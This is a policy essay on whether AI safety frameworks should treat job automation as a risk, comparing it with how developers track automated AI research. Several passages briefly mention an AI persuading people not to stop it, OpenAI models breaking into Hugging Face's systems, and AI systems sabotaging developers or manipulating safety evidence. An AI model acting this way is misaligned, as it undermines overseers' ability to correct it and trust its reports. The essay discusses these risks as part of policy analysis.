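In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the fifth criterion was the real technical reason for dropping persuasion. He partly defends the criterion, since it makes sense to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he objects that a very persuasive AI could convince people not to stop it. Each step might look reversible while people lost the will to reverse it. He adds that a framework is supposed to track dangers long before they become serious, and that by the time persuasion clearly met the criterion, it might be too late.

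The same could be true of job automation. Lost wages are repairable as long as workers can demand help and the government can pay for it, but mass displacement could weaken workers' bargaining power and the tax base. On this view, testers should ask whether a remedy exists today and whether the harm would damage society's ability to provide it.

The comparison with manipulation fits the later stages of automation better than the early ones. Job losses tend to make people angry rather than leave them content, as successful manipulation does. Europeans more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, so displacement may at first increase political pressure. That pressure would help only if it led to useful policies before workers lost much of their influence.

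Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that a developer should prepare only for harms it can describe in detail. The first version of the framework included "unknown unknowns" as a category, while the second handles new dangers by revising the list once somebody identifies them. His criticism is reasonable but doesn't help much with job automation, which people have already identified. The harder problem there is deciding what to measure and what score should cause concern.

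### Why laws look for a single incident

Legal requirements later brought persuasion back into OpenAI's safety documents. The company published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the newer document has a category for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations.

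OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A law can therefore restore a danger that a developer has removed from its list without making the developer test for it as it does for biological weapons.

The other categories are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which concerns the economy. The closest is loss of control, which includes AI actions that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. A model that enters a plumbing firm's invoices at the owner's request does not fall into any of these categories.

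The legal definition has a much lower threshold than OpenAI's own. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The $1 billion threshold equals a year's wages for 20,000 workers earning $50,000 each. But if 1,000 firms each lay off 20 bookkeepers over 18 months, those layoffs are not a single incident. It is also doubtful that a clause about property damage is meant to cover lost wages.

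This wording has practical advantages. If a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, investigators can date it, estimate the damage and ask which model was used. Nobody could do the same for 1,000 separate decisions to hire fewer bookkeepers. But the wording also makes the size of a harm matter less than whether it all comes from one event.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in the rules for reporting AI incidents. It cites Gomez and colleagues, who compared California's law with the EU's AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Even a series of well-documented layoffs linked to the same model would be hard to fit into such a system.

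The law might still cover economic harm. The AI Act's broad use of "systemic risk" leaves room for it, and the lack of an economic category in OpenAI's document is weak evidence of what European regulators could require. OpenAI's document is also open to additions. It introduces the single-incident clause with "including", so other kinds of severe harm may also count, and it says that its four categories are the ones it addresses "currently".

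Few other governments are likely to fill the gap soon. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models for economic harm or anything else.

### A safety report that does cover jobs

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists two systemic risks, the first being effects on the labor market and the second the risk to human autonomy.

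The report also kept jobs as a topic when it narrowed its scope in 2026. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser, and the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek were informal reviewers. A broad group of experts therefore considers labor disruption a suitable subject for a report on AI safety.

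But the report summarizes evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, so it can describe economists' disagreements without resolving them. A safety framework needs a test, a threshold and a commitment to act. One can consistently think that job automation belongs in such a report but is not ready for a safety framework.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that applies to both. Governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Publishing better measurements of job automation seems a fairly safe way to act early, because a mistaken measurement is easier to correct than a mistaken restriction on useful software.

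### The framework OpenAI is rewriting

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework, which gave it a chance to reconsider the list. The two main reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) are that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

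The planned changes concern how OpenAI monitors and controls its models and secures the computers it trains them on. The announcement doesn't mention economic harm.

The new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework on September 1, when it judged that Astra had reached the Critical level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how risky a system is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the safety reviews a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and then to public use.

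A safety case could cover any kind of harm, but these documents are about models that escape, deceive people or attack other systems. The rewrite is unlikely to add job automation, though OpenAI hasn't ruled it out.

### Where GDPval results appear

OpenAI reported GDPval scores in its launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, where they help show customers what the models can do. It publishes its Preparedness findings separately, as safety results. Its Preparedness Framework commits it to reporting its tests for each tracked category and why it decided to release a model. General work isn't a tracked category, so OpenAI doesn't have to include GDPval scores in those findings, and the scores can't trigger a safeguard.

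OpenAI has promised to publish its Preparedness findings with every frontier model. It has no similar obligation to publish GDPval scores, and it left the test out of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Economists who wanted to compare each new model's score with later changes in hiring would depend on OpenAI still finding the test useful for marketing, or on an outside company such as Artificial Analysis running its own version.

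## Why automated AI research is tracked and other work is not

Six of the twelve frameworks that METR compared explicitly cover the automation of AI research: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is the closest that safety frameworks come to treating the automation of a job as a danger, so the reasons for including it help in judging whether the frameworks should cover other jobs too.

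### The thresholds

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
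| Anthropic, until February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | AI R&D-5 | Cause two years of progress in one year, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024 |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Automated R&D in key domains | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power |
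| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Machine learning R&D acceleration | Speed up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Machine learning R&D automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost |

At High, OpenAI requires tighter security. It also wants to have made significant progress by then on the safeguards it will need at Critical, so High is partly a warning to prepare. OpenAI calls the faster pace of progress a lagging indicator. At the Critical pace, a generation of improvement, which OpenAI illustrates with the step from its o1 model to o3, would take about four weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm the acceleration, about three new generations would already exist.

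Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold in effect tested whether a model could replace a junior employee, but Anthropic was mainly worried that AI systems working inside the company might sabotage the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. The policy that took effect two weeks later covers sabotage separately and has no threshold for replacing junior employees.

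Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI as fields in which automated research could be dangerous. For now it tests only AI research, which probably suits AI systems best and is easier to assess. Its working test is still whether a model could compress two years of progress into one.

### Why faster research worries developers

The argument for tracking automated AI research is that a model could speed up the research behind the next one. If the next model is also better at research, it would speed up work on the one after that. New abilities would then arrive faster than people can test for them and build safeguards.

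OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Suppose a safety team needs six weeks to test each model and fix the problems it finds. The team would finish 14 weeks before the next generation at the 2024 pace, but at the four-week pace it would fall two weeks further behind with every generation unless it hired more people or shortened the tests.

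Automating AI research would also make every other danger arrive sooner. A developer that expected to have two years to prepare for a model that could design new biological weapons might have only a few months. One reason Anthropic gives for concentrating on AI research is that faster AI progress could bring the other threats in its policy very quickly. It adds that by then AI systems might do much of the research behind safety assessments, so people would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

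A risk framework tracks automated AI research because it could make the next model arrive sooner, which could undermine the rest of the framework. Automating bookkeeping harms bookkeepers who lose their jobs, but it has no obvious effect on how soon the next model arrives.

### A risk inside the company

AI research also suits a safety framework because much of it happens inside the company that wrote the framework. A developer can survey its researchers, inspect the code its models write and measure how much computing power it gives to AI agents. It can also stop an experiment without taking anything away from a customer.

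By contrast, a developer may not know that a plumbing firm uses its model for bookkeeping, because the firm bought its accounting software from another company. The developer can't see whether the firm later cuts its bookkeeper's hours, and it has no authority over that decision.

Once its models reach its AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. Nobody could keep comparable logs of hiring decisions at millions of businesses.

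But a developer that can stop its own research may not want to, because its rivals would carry on. This is partly why Anthropic weakened its promises in February 2026. GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about such constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic wants a verifiable way for developers in several countries to slow down or pause together, since a pause by one company would only change who leads.

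A developer has much more control over its own research than over its customers' hiring, but not enough over either to determine what happens across the industry.

### How developers measure automated research

Public tests can measure how well a model writes code or reproduces published research, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development.

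Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share alone doesn't determine the real speedup, which could be smaller if people spend a lot of time supervising Claude, or larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

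The amount of code is an even less reliable measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He et al. studied.

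In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to twice the usual rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers.

For the definition in its previous policy, Anthropic estimated that growth in computing power multiplied the effective amount of training by 4.2 a year, better algorithms by 2.8, and improvements after the main training by 3, for a combined factor of about 35 a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

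If computing power still grows by a factor of 4.2, the other two sources of progress have to supply a factor of about 290 instead of the usual 8.4, which means improving about 2.7 times as fast as before. Researchers' productivity might have to increase by even more than that, because good ideas get harder to find.

Developers mostly make these measurements themselves, and they have an interest in the result. A company can use a high figure to persuade investors that it is ahead, or a low one to avoid costly safeguards. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence established it.

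Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR based its own conclusion partly on other evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

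Outsiders can test part of the process. In one test, described by The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimates that people had needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and at that rate $10,000 would buy about a 4% gain from human researchers. The AI models made only small contributions, but they started from a version that people had already improved many times.

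### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI has helped with AI research for years, so a feedback loop alone isn't enough to cause the fast acceleration that developers fear. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed the same.

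Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers can reach the same level of capability with a third of the computing power. Greater efficiency leads to more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. The loop sustains itself if

r × u × c > 1

where r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale.

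Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if u is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They consider even 9% very likely too high, because people probably overstate how much AI helps them, and their labor is only one part of research.

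However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. The table shows how much this depends on the size of the gain and when it happened.

| Total gain in productivity | Gain per point if spread over all 16 points | Gain per point if it all came in the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 9% |
| 4 times | 9% | 19% |

Only the last figure exceeds 15%. The calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration, but not strong evidence against it. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI's value to its researchers has been rising quickly.

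A loop that isn't self-sustaining can still speed up research a lot. At 9% per point, r × u × c is a little under 0.6. An extra 1% of research effort first improves efficiency by 1%, the better models then add a little under 0.6%, and each later gain is smaller. In this calculation, the gains eventually add up to more than 2%. METR's objection that Anthropic overlooked acceleration before full automation is therefore serious.

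The loop could also weaken as it runs into limits. If a developer's code already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, perfecting the code can only double its speed. The supply of chips for experiments could be another bottleneck if AI agents produce ideas faster than the chips can test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

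These limits may not stop an acceleration soon enough to matter for safety. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) warns that a long, rapid acceleration is still possible. Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would start growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

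AI research may not start to accelerate itself at any particular level of capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the structure of the research process determines whether improvements amplify each other. The same model might produce a self-sustaining acceleration at a company that can quickly build its discoveries into the next model, but not at one that takes a year to do so. A threshold such as "can do an entry-level researcher's job" could therefore be reached well before the acceleration begins, or only after it.

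Cunningham and colleagues suggest data that developers could publish to reduce the uncertainty, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. They would also like randomized trials of how much research improves when models get better, and interviews with staff about what AI still does badly. Those methods could also be useful in an accounting firm.

### Research engineering is also paid work

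Research engineers write code, read technical documents, run tests and report the results. Software developers, one of the 44 occupations in GDPval, do much of the same work. A model that gets better at finding errors in training code will probably also get better at finding them in a bank's software.

A strict division between dangerous research and harmless ordinary work is therefore hard to defend as a description of what models can do. Anthropic's old entry-level threshold and OpenAI's High level describe labor substitution about as directly as a threshold for bookkeepers would, but they differ from it in the expected consequences of a model reaching them.

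The skills needed for AI research and for other work can also develop separately. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which increase economic output. AI improves more easily at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster or writing a valid mathematical proof. There is no such automatic check for a bookkeeper's explanation to the owner of why cash will be short in March.

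In one model of automated AI research, algorithmic progress can sustain itself even if only narrow capabilities improve. AI could become much better at designing training methods while improving slowly at ordinary office work for lack of suitable data. But narrow progress could also spill over into other work. An AI trying to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would soon affect jobs such as bookkeeping.

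### How ordinary work could speed up AI

Automating other work could also create a feedback loop, because the revenue can pay for chips and data. If a plumbing firm pays $5,000 a year for bookkeeping software, part of the fee may go to an AI developer, which can spend it on training a better model. The developer may also learn from how customers use the software.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include these economic loops, whose strength is added to that of the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of a little under 0.6, the economic loops need to add only a little over 0.4 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. With the paper's other estimates, a 6–7% increase in economic output per capability point would be enough, even without counting better data or more computing power for research. This rough calculation assumes that investment grows in proportion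 to output.

The economy is still far from that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The loop is stronger inside the AI industry. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that more capable models already help developers pay for more chips. But outside investment funds most of developers' spending. Investors who expect AI to take over bookkeeping in five years can pay for chips today, long before any bookkeeper loses her job.

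The best defense of the distinction is that only automated research speeds up further AI development quickly. A developer can use a better algorithm in its next training run, perhaps within weeks. Money from bookkeeping software first has to pay for chips, buildings and power lines, which can take years to obtain and depend on other people's consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects.

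This is a good reason to watch AI research more closely, but the two loops are hard to separate over longer periods. If a shortage of chips slows automated research, revenue from ordinary work helps pay for more chips. A government planning for the next ten years has to account for that revenue loop, though a safety team preparing for the next few months can mostly ignore it.

### Whether one result could warn of the other

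When Anthropic added its AI research threshold in 2024, it suggested that reaching the threshold might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Ordinary jobs such as bookkeeping have less in common with AI research than those fields do, but there are two reasons why automated AI research might be an early sign for them too.

AI developers face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than other firms do because they have skilled staff, modern code and early access to the best models. Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, which suggests that work can change quickly once a firm is ready. An accounting firm would probably move more slowly, since its work is harder for AI to check and clients may object to mistakes.

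Faster research could also mean that models able to replace other workers arrive sooner. Suppose that, at today's pace, a model able to do nearly all office work is ten years away. If progress were twice as fast, it would arrive in five years, and at OpenAI's Critical pace it would arrive in two. A tax reform that takes four years would be ready in time at the doubled pace but not at the Critical pace. Cunningham and colleagues note that adjusting to new technology may cost more the faster it arrives, and in Korinek and Suh's simulations the speed of automation largely determines whether wages collapse.

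This warning could be a false alarm if progress stays narrow. A labor ministry that learned of a sudden acceleration in AI research should check whether models were also improving at work that a computer can't easily grade, such as handling a client's complaint. If they were, a ministry that waited for the unemployment rate to rise before acting would lose much of the time the warning had given it to prepare.

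A high GDPval score is much weaker evidence of ability in AI research. Preparing a quote for medical equipment doesn't test whether a model can think of a useful experiment, and developers have more direct tests of that. The score might help predict how much a developer could earn from office work, although sales figures would be a better predictor.

An accounting firm could use the idea behind Anthropic's index to rate how much of its own work AI leads. If a sample of firms did this and someone other than an AI developer checked the ratings, the results would be more direct evidence about bookkeepers than GDPval or the automation of AI research.

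## Objections to making economic disruption a safety domain, and the replies

AI safety researchers mostly study how people could misuse AI or lose control of it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk may be the damage AI does to people's agency and economic dignity at work.

### What the advocates ask for

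Hazra and colleagues cite research that found online job posts fell 21% for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release, and 17% for image creation after image generators appeared. They compare AI companies to what economists call extractive institutions, which concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. As AI makes skills less scarce, workers lose bargaining power, while investors lose little because their income comes from capital.

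Their recommendations include better unemployment insurance, retraining, watermarks on AI-generated content, and royalties for people whose work trains the models. None of these tests whether a model can replace workers. They also don't ask developers to slow down, because they expect progress would often move elsewhere.

The "We Must Act Now" statement that Acemoglu signed in July 2026 is even less specific. In 88 words, the signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organizers. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports that nearly 2,000 people had signed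 within days, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. The article attributes this breadth to the statement's short, vague text.

The statement proposes no policy and doesn't mention testing models, so an economist could sign it and still oppose a safety threshold for job automation. The economics blogger Noah Smith explains in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (2026) that he declined to sign because the organizers might later publish specific proposals, and people would assume he supported them.

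Some critics of treating economic disruption as a safety domain doubt that AI will do lasting harm to workers as a whole. Others think it might, but don't want developers to handle the problem or don't trust model tests to detect it.

### Past fears of mass unemployment

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues in a 2026 Cato Institute podcast that people have predicted mass unemployment from new machines many times, and it has never lasted. His examples are printing, which did not leave monks idle, and tractors, which did not put farmers permanently out of work. He says people who expect otherwise commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. The venture capital firm a16z makes the same argument in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen has written that "technology doesn't destroy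 jobs and never will."

Many economists hold a milder version of this view. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a February speech that new technologies often create winners and losers at first but bring broadly shared gains in the longer run (Federal Reserve, 2026). *We Must Act Now – Warning on AI* (beSpacific, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, conducted a month before the statement. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, three expected growth, and five expected net losses.

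How reassuring the historical record is depends on what AI is compared with. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has never happened in n similar cases has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Cochrane mentions the last 500 technical innovations, which would give a chance of about 0.2%, but he also compares AI to the steam engine and the internet. If the only fair comparisons are steam, electricity, computers and the internet, the chance is 1 in 6. A perfect record over a handful of cases therefore isn't very strong evidence, though neither figure is a forecast.

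The historical record is also less comforting for the workers directly affected. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanized loom spread. Cochrane agrees that skilled weavers lost wages but emphasizes that total textile employment increased dramatically. But cheaper production doesn't always save jobs within an industry. In farming, productivity grew so much faster than demand that employment collapsed.

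Cochrane says that in the long run we should worry about wages, if anything, rather than jobs. This is a significant concession, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages collapse while everyone still has work. The lump-of-labor argument shows why people can usually find work, but not what that work will pay.

Advocates mainly reply that the change could be faster this time. Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. He may be right, but employment data don't show it yet. Smith points out that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. He wrote in March that each panic about AI and jobs had so far been a false alarm, though he allowed that this could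 change.

The history objection gives good reason to doubt predictions of permanent mass unemployment, but much less reason not to check whether AI differs from earlier machines. Past technologies left people with tasks the machines couldn't do, and a work test can help show how many remain.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance at different speeds. A developer first has to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and firms and laws may have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model doesn't necessarily affect the economy sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*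 (2025).

Air traffic control, an example of the last stage, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. AI also tends to speed up parts of the work that earlier software had already made efficient, while bottlenecks such as regulation remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. They worry less about how quickly capabilities improve because employers, courts and governments have many chances to shape the outcome. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summarizes his policy advice as improving resilience and promoting diffusion. A safety threshold that delayed the sale of useful models would slow diffusion.

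Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence includes a case of adoption changing quickly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. They would distinguish this from reorganizing a firm, which takes much longer, but a firm that gets AI through a routine software update could skip some of that work.

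The Census data on AI adoption mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so high test scores can't refute it. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself.

They still want to know when capabilities change. They plan to turn HAL, their project for comparing AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents cross capability thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. They consider these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for such effects, and describe the project as a way to understand the present rather than predict the future.

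The best-known case for slow adoption is therefore compatible with using model tests to assess job automation. It does count against treating a crossed threshold as proof of imminent job losses, or responding to one by holding back the model. Tawil adds that adoption could be slow at first and then speed up abruptly after a research breakthrough. In that case, governments would want both capability tests and adoption data.

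### Work is what the product is for

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wants to build such systems, so it would trigger a safety threshold for economically valuable work just as it approached its goal.

Ryan Bourne, who hosts the Cato Institute podcast, says that many of the economy's long-run productivity gains come from machines replacing human labor. Policies that steer AI away from replacing people could therefore prevent much of the growth that makes AI worth having.

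One reply is that developers already track capabilities they want as risks. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, and it still treats automated AI research as a danger. An AI that finds security flaws helps the people who have to fix them, but it can also help attackers. A safety threshold means a capability calls for precautions, not that it is bad. OpenAI also states in its charter that it aims for this technology to benefit all of humanity, and it can't tell whether it is achieving that without finding out who loses work.

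Acemoglu rejects the goal of building artificial general intelligence. In a post that Axios quotes, he calls the focus on it "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work." On his view, a warning about AI replacing workers would come at the right time.

Part of the purpose objection still stands. A developer can sell a tool that finds security flaws to defenders and try to keep it from attackers. But when a developer sells a tool that does bookkeeping, the same sale produces both the benefit and the harm, so the usual safeguards can't separate them. A high score on a work test is therefore a poor reason to stop a release, though it could be a good reason to prepare for the release's effects.

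### Attention to mass-casualty dangers

Another objection is that safety teams have limited time and should spend it on dangers that could kill many people. Hazra and colleagues say this argument is popular in the AI safety community. Smith holds a version of it. He thinks AI is a very severe security threat that governments must act on, but that inaction might be the right policy on jobs. In the podcast, Bourne finds it striking that the economists' statement names job displacement rather than cyberattacks, fraud or military misuse.

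Hazra and colleagues reply that job losses could contribute to a catastrophe by weakening society gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. They add that people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks, so those risks shouldn't be the only concern of AI safety. The second argument is weak because people are also bad at judging the long-term effects of AI on jobs.

Critics have some grounds to object that the proposal is too broad. Besides jobs, it covers copyright, students' essays, the quality of peer review and the gap between rich and poor countries. Each may deserve attention, but a safety team that tried to assess all of them would have less time to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

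Assessing only job automation would take less away from existing safety work, because economists and accountants can grade office tasks, and few of them would otherwise be testing models for biological risk. OpenAI has also already paid for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

The greater danger is that people stop taking thresholds seriously. If OpenAI had set a GDPval threshold at 50%, its models would have crossed it by February 2026, yet total US employment hadn't visibly fallen by the middle of the year. After a few such alarms, a company's leaders might pay less attention when a model crosses a threshold in biology. This is a strong argument for keeping job automation separate from thresholds that can stop a release, at least until the tests predict effects on employment, but it isn't an argument against publishing the scores.

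### Who decides how fast work changes

Axios quotes Cochrane as saying he is glad that no "self-appointed 'policy maker'" tried to steer the steam engine. He worries that governments would slow AI down to protect people with political influence, as some have done for taxi drivers. Smith asks who would do the steering and imagines a panel of experts encouraging and discouraging research more or less at random.

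Both criticize governments and expert panels, but the objection applies even more to AI companies, which nobody elected. If OpenAI withheld a model to protect bookkeepers, it would keep their pay up at the expense of small firms that want cheaper bookkeeping. Voters might or might not want that trade-off, but OpenAI's board has no special authority to make it for them.

The obvious reply is that developers influence the speed of change anyway, by choosing which skills to train, what to charge and when to release. Voters also didn't ask them to decide which questions about viruses a model should answer. But almost everyone agrees that biological attacks should be prevented, so a developer that refuses to help with one is enforcing a widely shared rule. There is no similar agreement about how many people a country should employ in an occupation such as bookkeeping.

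Cochrane also wants anyone who proposes regulation to identify a market failure, show how the regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulation itself could fail. A bookkeeper's loss of pay to cheaper software isn't a market failure in the usual sense, because someone else saves what she loses. A recession caused by AI would come closer, because employers who replace workers don't pay for the sales that nearby shops lose.

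Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, proposes a compromise in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026). He opposes what he calls upstream governance, building guardrails before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. His edited version of the statement keeps the call to study the economics of AI but replaces the guardrails with "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively." A reader replied that institutions may not be able to catch up with a technology that moves faster than they can legislate.

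The mandate objection is convincing against developers that hold back models to save jobs, but it hardly applies to measuring what the models can do and publishing the results. Elected governments have a mandate, and they could respond more quickly, as McAfee wants, if developers told them what was coming.

### Warnings that double as advertising

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That is a warning to workers, but an employer or investor could also hear it as a sales pitch. Weiss-Blatt's 2024 paper *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* examines the incentives behind alarm about AI more generally. Cochrane suspects academics of a different motive, and says the economists' call for more research sounds like a request for funding.

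The statement's signatories did include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*, and executives at Google, according to Newsday. But the industry's interests are mixed. The Next Web also reports that days before the statement appeared, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were softening their job forecasts and describing AI as a productivity aid. McAfee complains that the statement leads with job losses when AI already has a public relations problem. a16z, which calls the job apocalypse a fantasy, invests in AI companies that could lose money if a worried public demanded regulation.

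A speaker's motives affect how much weight to give a warning, but they don't determine whether it is true. A developer's prediction of mass job losses is weak evidence on its own, and so is an investor's assurance that there won't be any.

The incentives matter more if the developer also runs the test. As with measures of automated AI research, a company could want a high score for marketing or a low one to avoid costly safeguards. This is a good reason to have outsiders run the test and check whether the model performed as well as it could.

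### Objections to the tests themselves

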